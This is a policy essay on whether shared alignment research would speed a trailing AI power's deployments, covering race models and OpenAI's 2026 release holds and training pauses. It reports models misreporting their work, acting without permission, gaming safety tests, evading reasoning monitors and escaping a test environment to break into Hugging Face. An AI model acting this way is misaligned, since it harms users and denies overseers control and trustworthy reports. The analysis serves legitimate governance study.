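# Is a trailing AI power held back by unsolved alignment problems?

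## What does it mean for a trailing power to be held back by alignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including when no one is checking. Much of this work happens in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, when developers shape how it follows instructions and behaves. Alignment has become a more practical concern as companies turn chatbots into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

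An office manager might ask an agent to clear the list of overdue invoices by Friday, and give it access to the accounts and to email. The agent is capable of emailing customers to ask for payment, but its training rewarded tasks that looked finished, so it marks every invoice as paid, which empties the list, and reports the job done. In this case the business is missing some cash. For more capable systems with more access, the larger fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person with bad ends uses a model to cause harm, and the model may be doing exactly what that person asked.

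### The speed-up worry

Suppose a company at the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time) finds a reliable fix for faults like the invoice agent's. It could share the fix with a trailing power, meaning a state and its companies when their best systems are less capable than the frontier. A trailing developer is a single company in that position. The speed-up worry is that sharing the fix would let the trailing power develop or deploy AI sooner.

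Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe two ways that safety research could help a rival. Some safety techniques also improve a model's performance. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. Other safety advances may make a system fitter to deploy without changing its abilities. A leading state has particular reason to hesitate to share safety research if its rival would gain most from it. Bucknall and colleagues still judge that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, may suit cooperation well.

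In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, who holds that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as their lead over China allows. On that view, each month a rival gains leaves democracies one month less for caution, which is partly why it matters whether alignment problems hold the rival back.

Whether sharing alignment work would shorten the leader's lead depends on what the trailing power would do without it. If that power would deploy unsafe systems anyway, sharing would make the systems safer without bringing deployment forward, which benefits everyone their failures could harm, including the leader. The Cold War offers a rough precedent. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation,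 with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union already had the bomb and was not waiting for better safeguards before deploying it.

The other possibility is that the trailing power has a working model but will not release it until it trusts that the model is safe. A better alignment method could then allow an earlier release.

Which description fits turns on the binding constraint, the limit that decides the date of a deployment, so that easing any other limit changes nothing. If a company will finish training a model in June and could make it acceptably safe by April, help that moves the safety work up to February still leaves the release in June. Had the safety work been due in September, the same two months of help would have brought the release forward to July. Greater help could have brought it forward to June, and no further, because training would then set the date. (The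 formal version of this argument has more moving parts, and comes next.)

A developer's risk tolerance, the highest risk of serious failure at which it will still deploy, determines how long it waits. A company may release a chatbot readily but hesitate over an agent that can move money, and it may grow more careful as its models get stronger. So "would deploy anyway" and "waits for safety" describe a developer's attitude to a particular system at a particular time. Both attitudes could exist in China at once, among its many developers and its government.

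### Usefulness, fear and law

Alignment problems could delay a deployment through the market, the developer's own caution or a government's orders. Shared alignment research would reduce each kind of delay to a different degree.

Alignment problems can hold a developer back commercially even if nobody worries about safety. Customers will not keep paying for an agent that marks unpaid invoices as paid. If a product fails too often to be useful, better alignment simply makes it a better product. This complicates the division above. A company willing to take any risk and release anything it could sell may still gain months from an alignment advance, since the advance makes its product sellable. Feedback training is the obvious historical candidate for such an advance.

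When caution holds a developer back, its system is useful enough to sell, but the developer keeps it behind a safety gate, a safety condition that must be met before a developer or government allows deployment. If the developer fears that the system will act against instructions, alignment research directly addresses the problem. If it fears misuse, alignment research is less certain to help, because a model that perfectly follows its user's wishes will also follow a criminal's. Training a model to refuse harmful requests counts as aligning it with the developer's wishes, but how well this works depends on who has the model afterwards.

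Governments can set their own limits on access to AI systems, for reasons that may have little to do with how the systems behave. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Making the model more obedient would not obviously lead the government to lift a rule based on users' nationality. Chinese regulators were reported in July to be weighing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A state might impose such limits because it fears losing control of a system, or because it wants to keep a strong hacking tool to itself. Foreign alignment research could loosen limits imposed for the first reason but would be irrelevant to those imposed for the second.

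### Four kinds of deployment

Deploying a system means putting it to use, whether by selling access, publishing the weights, using it inside the company, or fielding it in government or the military. The answer to the speed-up question may differ for each.

When a developer sells access to a model, the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for trouble and patch or withdraw the model, so mistakes are relatively easy to correct, and the developer may be willing to release a system it does not fully trust. Customers also complain quickly, so ordinary unreliability should matter most in this kind of deployment.

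A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. No one can recall such a model, and a user with modest skill can train it to stop refusing requests. This should make a developer who fears misuse more hesitant to publish weights, though much of the harm would fall on other people. Open weights also benefit users. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, a newsletter essay by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster, defines a lead as a set of tasks that a user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. Some tasks require both a strong model and the freedom to run it on one's own machines without the developer's permission. For users with such tasks, China may be ahead regardless of benchmark results.

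A company may use its newest model to write code or help build its successor months before any release. This internal use involves no customers, and regulators often do not know about it. The concern is loss of control much more than misuse by strangers, and a safety check that applies only to public release does not address it.

State and military use may matter most to people who worry about rivalry between powers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting models a year or two behind America's and trying to win by being first to put them into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting. If that is the plan, the date that matters is when a system goes into a factory or a weapon, and outsiders may learn of it late or never. Reliability is very important in these uses, since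 a drone that ignores orders is useless to a commander.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) imagines what might happen when a Chinese company builds a model equal to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic system whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. The company could publish the weights within hours. It could give the model to ministries first, then to trusted companies, and finally to consumers with limited access. Or the model could stay inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. Someone who counted public releases would record the model in the third case as held back, although its owners had deployed it in two of the four senses.

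### Who trails, and by how much

The debate is mostly about China as the trailing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmark tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The widest gap was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024. The narrowest was four months.

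Those data stop at the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not. It puts the average lag since January at four months, or eight index points. But on Epoch AI's own trend, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier rises in jumps. A strong new American model widens the gap in points at once, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model matching it.

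Other testers mostly find a wider gap than four months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, the flagship of one of China's best-known developers, about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, two of them held-out tests whose questions developers had not been able to train on. Holding questions back seems to make a difference, since Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis Hindustan Times reported in June, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He suspects that Chinese companies, perhaps without meaning to, "teach to the test". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, six to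 seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking tasks alone.

Some estimates of the gap are lower. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026) puts it at three to six months. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a percentage difference in test scores doesn't measure how far behind China is in time, and it shrinks whenever both sides approach the top of a test. It also depends heavily on the test. In the late November standings in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 47, more than a quarter lower.

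By December 2026 most writers were still using roughly the original figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. ChinaTalk, in an article on what would happen if the United States slowed down, adds two months to Epoch AI's seven. It does so because Epoch AI dates models by public release, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months and Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The two months are one writer's estimate, but the reasoning is sound, so the gap in internal use is probably wider than the gap in products. Seven months seems a fair working figure for public releases, though if it is wrong, the private tests suggest that it is too low.

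These figures don't show what causes the lag. American companies have far more compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), and Chinese companies close part of the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. Their list for the American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models as assistants, but not alignment research.

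Some companies outside China also trail, and they are useful for comparison because they face different laws and mostly have easier access to chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 scores, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was 14 points below OpenAI's o3, or about a year's progress at the usual rate, though both were released that April. In May, the French company Mistral was 12 points below o3 with Mistral Medium 3. Meta has since moved up, and Ahmed's November standings place it between Anthropic and Moonshot. Elon Musk's xAI is a borderline case because its Grok 4 matched o3 in July 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 four weeks later.

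## When would better alignment let a trailing developer move faster?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that alignment could become the binding constraint on deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He urged Americans who wanted to beat China to invest far more in alignment because they would need it before they could deploy AGI. If he was right, and the same holds in China, the worry that better alignment would help a trailing developer move faster is well founded.

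Part of his case was that society probably wouldn't let a company deploy a system with a significant chance of destroying humanity, such as 10%. He expected a reaction like the one to covid, which few Americans worried about in February 2020, a few weeks before the country shut down. Newspapers, employees, company boards and national security officials would put pressure on a company whose system looked dangerous. He didn't expect the reaction to be wise, but a clumsy, over-cautious one would block deployment even more firmly and so make a convincing solution more valuable.

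Aschenbrenner also argued that a company could hardly sell a superhuman model across the economy if it couldn't be sure that the model would obey the law. Today's alignment methods rely on people judging what a model does, and people can't reliably judge, for example, 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. He thought researchers could solve this, but he worried that an improvised solution, even one that worked, would leave everyone unsure of it until very late. Nobody, he thought, would accept "probably not" as an answer to whether the system would go haywire. He claimed only that safety could block deployment, but he reasoned that if it did so in half of all possible futures, alignment would still be extremely valuable commercially. He wondered whether companies would then start to treat their alignment techniques as trade secrets.

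Some critics replied that the pressure he described comes mostly from rules, which governments might not adopt. Such rules would require experts to demand rigour, officials to listen to the right experts, and governments to have some leverage over the companies. Officials might instead get excited about AI's promise and ignore the danger. Markets also give companies little reason to work on the more speculative safety problems. Other critics objected to the talk of a race, which has a poor record with nuclear weapons and which American AI companies use to argue against regulation.

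The first reply matters most for a trailing power, because nearly every source of pressure on Aschenbrenner's list is American. A Chinese developer doesn't have to fear a New York Times investigation or a Senate hearing at home, but its government can order it to stop a release. Aschenbrenner's argument is also about AGI, so it may not apply to today's chatbots.

### The latest date decides

In a simple model, a deployment needs a capable enough system, the chips to run it, approval from anyone who can forbid it, and alignment good enough for the developer to go ahead. It happens once the last of these four requirements is met.

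The numbers in this example are invented. A trailing developer will have a capable system in month 6, approval in month 8 and enough chips in month 10. A foreign company then shares a method that brings the alignment date forward to month 4.

| Situation | Alignment ready without help | Deployment without help | Deployment with help | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment nearly done | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
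| Alignment far off | 14 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Alignment far off, chips ready in month 5 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

If the developer would have solved alignment by month 7 anyway, the help saves no time, because the developer has to wait for chips until month 10. If alignment would have taken until month 14, the help moves that date ten months earlier but saves the developer only four months, because the chips still arrive in month 10.

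The bottom row shows the same developer with better access to chips. Approval now comes last, in month 8, and the same alignment help saves six months. So American export controls on chips limit how much a Chinese developer could gain from American alignment research, and relaxing them would increase that gain. A government that considers chip exports and safety cooperation separately will misjudge the downside of at least one.

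Outsiders rarely know any of these dates. Someone who thinks the developer is equally likely to solve alignment in month 7 or month 14 should expect sharing to save two months on average, since it has an even chance of saving four months or none. That is a drawback, but it is much smaller than the ten months by which the method moves the alignment date.

The dates can also depend on each other. Suppose a regulator takes three months to review a system and won't begin until the developer has both a finished model and evidence that it is safe. The model is finished in month 6, and the chips needed for deployment arrive in month 10. If alignment is ready in month 9, the review ends and deployment happens in month 12. If help makes alignment ready by month 6, the review ends in month 9 and deployment happens in month 10, two months sooner. Comparing only month 9 for alignment with month 10 for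 chips would wrongly suggest that alignment wasn't holding the developer back.

Alignment work also uses chips and engineers. If a developer spends a tenth of its compute on safety training and testing, and a shared method halves that, it has 5% to 6% more compute for everything else. That helps even a developer limited mainly by chips, though not by much. A method that also makes the model more capable, as feedback training did, directly helps the developer reach a given level of capability sooner.

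Using a new model inside the company takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers, and usually needs no approval. A developer could therefore have enough chips to let the model work on the company's code, but hold off until it trusts the model, while the public launch waits for more chips. Better alignment would then speed up the internal use, which outsiders can't see, but not the public launch.

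### How much risk will the developer accept?

The alignment date depends on both the developer and the technology. It is the date when the developer's estimate of the risk falls to a level it will accept or, for a company that cares only about sales, when the product works well enough to sell.

Suppose a trailing developer has a system that sells, the chips to run it and approval to deploy it, and the system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A shared alignment method would cut that to 4%. These numbers are invented too. A developer that ignores risk would deploy on the same day either way, so sharing the method would lower the chance of disaster without helping the developer deploy any sooner.

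Suppose a developer tolerates a 5% risk and would need eight months to reach that level by itself. If the leader shares a method that lowers the risk to 4%, the developer deploys at once instead of waiting. Its deployment is no more dangerous than it would have been, but the world faces the danger eight months sooner. The main drawback is the lost lead time. A leader seven months ahead in capability would have been 15 months ahead in deployment, and sharing the method cuts that lead back to seven months.

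How much that matters depends on what the leader would have done with the extra eight months. If it would have tested its own systems more carefully, sharing makes the frontier somewhat less safe. If it would have raced ahead regardless, it loses commercial and military advantage instead.

The shared method triggers an immediate deployment only if the developer's risk tolerance lies between 4% and 10%. A developer that accepts 12% would have deployed at 10% anyway, and one that accepts only 2% still waits at 4%, though perhaps not for as long. Anyone who worries that the method would speed up a particular Chinese company is therefore assuming that the company is careful enough to be waiting now and relaxed enough to stop waiting once it has the method.

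A developer can also use the safety gain to release a riskier system, which researchers call risk compensation. Suppose the developer with a 5% tolerance already sells a limited agent that drafts payments for a person to approve, with a 1% chance of disaster. It holds back the full version, which sends the money itself, because the risk is 10%. The shared method lowers that risk to 4%, so the developer releases the full version. The chance of disaster from its products has risen from 1% to 4%, even though the method worked. This can happen without a rival, but competition makes the riskier version more tempting.

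The worst alignment method to share is one that lowers a developer's estimate of the risk without lowering the risk itself. For example, a training technique might teach a model to behave well only on the standard safety tests, so that the developer's estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 4% while the true chance stays at 10%. A careful developer that would have waited at 10% now deploys immediately, which eliminates the leader's lead time and puts everyone in more danger. The method does no additional harm in the hands of a reckless developer, which would have deployed at 10% anyway.

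A better test could also slow a careful developer down by exposing a hidden fault, which would raise the developer's estimate of the risk. Sharing safety research therefore does not always speed up a rival, even one with a safety gate.

### Formal models of a race

We have assumed so far that the trailing developer's tolerance for risk is fixed. In a race, that tolerance depends on what the other side is doing, and a few researchers have tried to work out how.

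*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to model this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

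In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. The cut also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n equally matched teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ / (e × n), or at total safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

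Armstrong and colleagues did not include a shared alignment method in their model, but one is easy to add. If a breakthrough halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ. In the race between two teams with maximal enmity, the chance of disaster then falls from 50% to zero. A higher μ lowers the danger in every version of their model. They find that information about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but they list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity.

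They also give a reason to protect a lead. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader can only be as safe as its lead allows. Suppose the leader's safety level is s and the runner-up is behind by a gap d. The runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just under s − d, and this is worth doing if s × e is larger than d, where e is enmity. The leader therefore settles at a safety level of d / e. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the leader drops to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. So an alignment advance that also makes the runner-up more capable could do harm here by making the leader less careful.

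But every team in this model builds as fast as its precautions allow, so the model cannot represent a safety gate, where a developer holds back a finished system until it trusts it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from one to three, and in each round it has some chance of moving up. Each then chooses whether to deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches level three can no longer cause a disaster, so waiting can be worthwhile. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by less than 1, so the model excludes leaders who would prefer a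 shared disaster to a rival's victory.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivalry is bitter and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners and takes the risk of using the technology. In that case, the shared danger falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to take that risk.

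Stafford and colleagues also consider the technology becoming safer for both sides at once, which is a reasonable way to model an alignment advance that everybody receives. In a worked example from their preliminary draft, with a fairly low enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold off on deploying it. Above about 20%, the leader can hold off too, and the two deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. So an advance that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it brings the laggard's deployment forward and raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster. A much larger advance that makes the powerful version nearly safe lowers that overall chance.

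In the model, a safety advance is more likely to reduce the overall danger when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are already deploying dangerous systems, so making those systems safer doesn't change what they do. Moderate rivals are holding back, and a modest safety advance can be enough to make them deploy. This is awkward for the usual worry that safety research will speed China up, because the people who most want to withhold that research tend to be those who think the rivalry is most bitter. They can reply that the model measures only the chance of a shared disaster, while they fear a Chinese victory more than an accident.

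Like the examples about months, these results rest on invented numbers, and the 17% and 20% would change with different assumptions. They also describe the safest outcome the two states could settle on, and real states may do worse. I trust the direction of the effects more than their size.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lets people explore similar trade-offs. It starts from a thought experiment in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, but not all of them, and tell every relevant company and government. If developers respond by building stronger systems, the method may not work on some of them.

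A leader could also ask for something in return for sharing its alignment methods. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each side does better by keeping to it. But when the advantage of being first is large, it works only if the gap between the two sides is moderate. An American company or government might offer its alignment methods on condition that Chinese developers don't publish the weights of models with strong hacking skills. Sharing the methods may speed China up, but the US would get a delay in the release of those weights in return.

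### Sharing with a rival in practice

Most proposals for cooperation with China avoid this problem by choosing less sensitive subjects. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety advances can make a rival's system more fit to deploy, and they add two risks unrelated to speed. Joint work can expose secrets, for instance when researchers need to know how a country's power grid works to test whether a model could help attack it. It can also give a hostile partner a chance to plant a backdoor. They see more risk in shared infrastructure and joint testing of models than in the verification and protocol work they favour. Verification mostly confirms what a developer already says about its system, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

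For the same reasons, these lower-risk areas probably do less for safety. A document that records common knowledge won't cut a system's chance of disaster from 10% to 4%. It might still bring a deployment forward if a regulator is waiting for an agreed standard before approving anything. Bucknall and colleagues compare the areas by their risks and leave the benefits for later work, so the trade-off between the two is still an open question.

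RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) comes to a similar view. It presents the American decision to share nuclear weapon locks (Permissive Action Links) with the Soviet Union as a precedent for making a competitor safer out of self-interest. It also warns that help with safety could advance Chinese capabilities, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting are a safer choice than technical work.

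The nuclear-lock precedent would be most informative if American officials had worried that the locks would make a country more willing to deploy its weapons. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, reports that existing studies do list a fear of this kind, that a state with help guarding against accidents and unauthorised use may adopt a riskier nuclear posture. For example, a government that stores its warheads apart from its missiles because it fears theft or a rogue officer might put the two together once it had good locks.

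Ding compares four US decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technologies. The United States shared basic technologies with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963 and complex ones with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld complex ones from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Three of these decisions fit the idea that Americans were afraid of speeding up deployment, since the Soviet Union and Russia already had large arsenals in the field, while Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998 and was still building up its force. China fits less well because it had had nuclear weapons since 1964. Ding instead argues that scientists can pass on complex safety technology only by working closely together, and that without enough trust they can't do this and still protect their secrets. On his account, the fear of a riskier posture existed but did not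 decide these cases.

The cases also can't show whether the fear was justified. The Soviet Union and Russia had already deployed nuclear weapons, so locks couldn't have brought forward a first deployment. Pakistan, where locks might have visibly changed the date, didn't get the complex ones. So the nuclear record provides very little evidence about a rival that is waiting to deploy.

Some people who worked on the weapons seem to have taken for granted that a nuclear state would deploy them with or without the locks. Ding quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as saying of the locks, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." His examples were India, Pakistan, China and Iran. The Americans hadn't waited for safety either. President Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, and Stafford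 and colleagues note that he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". They also recall that physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test in 1945, partly because their country had feared a German bomb, even though some worry remained that the test might set off a catastrophe.

The precedent of the bomb is less comforting when applied to AI. A lock adds nothing to a warhead's power and can prevent its use in a crisis if the code doesn't arrive, whereas an alignment method can also make a product good enough to sell.

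### What would reveal a safety gate?

A developer's own statements are weak evidence that it is waiting for safety, since any company can say it puts safety first. A written policy is somewhat better evidence because employees and regulators can hold the company to it, but a company that has never had to delay anything under its policy hasn't shown that it would.

Much better evidence would be a finished model that the developer held back for a stated safety reason, then released soon after fixing the fault. Delays have many causes, and caution is a more flattering explanation than a model that isn't good enough yet. Outsiders should therefore look for signs that the model already worked, such as test scores or reports from early customers, and that the developer had chips to spare. A company that is limiting customers' use of its existing models probably couldn't have launched a new one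 even without the safety problem.

A developer that holds back a model should give a specific reason at the time. "The agent deletes files that users told it to leave alone" describes a fault that researchers can fix and outsiders can check for after the release, while "further testing" is too vague to check. The fault should also be one of alignment, because fear of misuse or a ministry's order can hold back a model that behaves well.

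Timing helps show whether an alignment problem was holding back a release. If the release comes a week after the fix, that is good evidence that it was, unless a new data centre opened or a licence came through in the same week. The evidence is also stronger if the delay cost the company something, such as sales lost to a rival that launched first.

If a company ships a model with a known serious fault, that is evidence that unsolved alignment problems don't hold back its releases, at least for systems of that kind. The company might still be more cautious with a much stronger model. The most direct test of whether better alignment speeds up releases would be a new alignment method that several developers adopt at about the same time. If the developers that had been holding back models released them within weeks, while the others kept to their schedules, the method very likely brought those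 releases forward.

All of this evidence is easier to find in public releases than elsewhere. A developer that holds a model back has no duty to disclose that the model exists, so some gates may block releases without any public record.

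## Have alignment problems held back developers outside China?

The clearest public case of a developer holding back a model over alignment is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it had fallen short of OpenAI's safety standards in internal tests, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

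Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking the user for permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. An agent that marks unpaid invoices as paid has much the same faults, but an Astra model that exceeds its instructions can do far more damage, because OpenAI had already put the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, at the top risk level of its safety policy for hacking ability.

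GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models in one respect, as it was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Training a model to keep trying when it meets an obstacle may also teach it to get around deliberate obstacles, such as a request for permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing the choice in similar terms: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A method that made models persistent without making them overstep would have removed both the trade-off and OpenAI's stated reason for waiting.

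OpenAI had recently claimed great progress on this problem. It reported that in its test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that surround the public product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, Mint reports. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra when this finding became public.

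### What OpenAI released instead

This case has most of the signs of a real safety gate. OpenAI had a planned release date and a product to put the model in, and it named specific alignment faults at the time. The delay probably also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model for office work and programming, on the same day news of the cancellation broke.

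OpenAI never released a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to keep the same base model for later versions, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, and use further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the right behaviour. Since OpenAI planned to keep the base model, the fault was probably in post-training, which takes much less time to redo than training a whole model.

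OpenAI went ahead with the rest of the 6.1 family. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a sibling model called GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October and includes tests of whether the model heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers who would have had a better Astra sometime in October waited 17 to 47 days longer, which is roughly the most time a ready-made fix from someone else could have saved them.

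GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly fix the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In the new version's safety card, OpenAI reports that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports to users. It was also easier to talk out of its rules, at least in early tests. OpenAI responded to that weakness by changing what the model refuses. It said it was investigating the cause of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

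In September OpenAI held back a model partly because the model reported its work inaccurately. Seven weeks later it released one that reported its obstacles less fully than the version already on sale. Leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than misstating what the model did, and OpenAI may have judged that the new version stayed within its permissions well enough. Its risk tolerance may also have risen. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply, but unsolved honesty problems of the kind found in GPT-6.2 Astra evidently didn't stop a release.

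Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the safety card, doubts that the scores mean much. He thinks that alignment tests grow more misleading as models improve, so a similar score suggests that OpenAI is losing ground. The card gives this view some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A safety gate that depends on such tests catches only the faults a model shows while being watched, so OpenAI's real risk could rise while its estimate stays the same.

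Fear of misuse also limited the release. In an internal test on recent flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on risky requests, and it concedes that the new version is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. The model stayed on sale with these limits. Better alignment might allow looser limits if it helped a model distinguish defenders from attackers, but much of that difficulty lies in knowing who the user is.

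### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training in 2026. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

According to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in. The agents had been running without them because OpenAI believed the test environment was sealed. The danger that led to the August pause arose inside the company before any release, so a government that checked only finished products would have missed it. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and required an alignment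 test before its own staff could use the model as a coding agent.

The second pause followed on 20 September, when a research model in training, which OpenAI had meant to keep offline, reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The halt lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart about three weeks later, so the pause would have seemed much longer to outsiders.

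OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems rather than to make its models trustworthy. It had other AI agents look for ways out of those systems, and they found weaknesses in nearly every service that gave them some limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

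A developer that can't trust a model can sometimes contain it more securely and continue. OpenAI attributed its new rule to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It didn't need better alignment to restart training, though better alignment might let it restore internet access in training, which could help if models learn useful skills from the live web. In the earlier model of dates, containment was a quicker way to meet the alignment requirement, and it delayed OpenAI by 11 days. A trailing developer could do the same with good security engineers and no alignment advance, but only for work that can be done offline, which excludes agents that handle customers' email.

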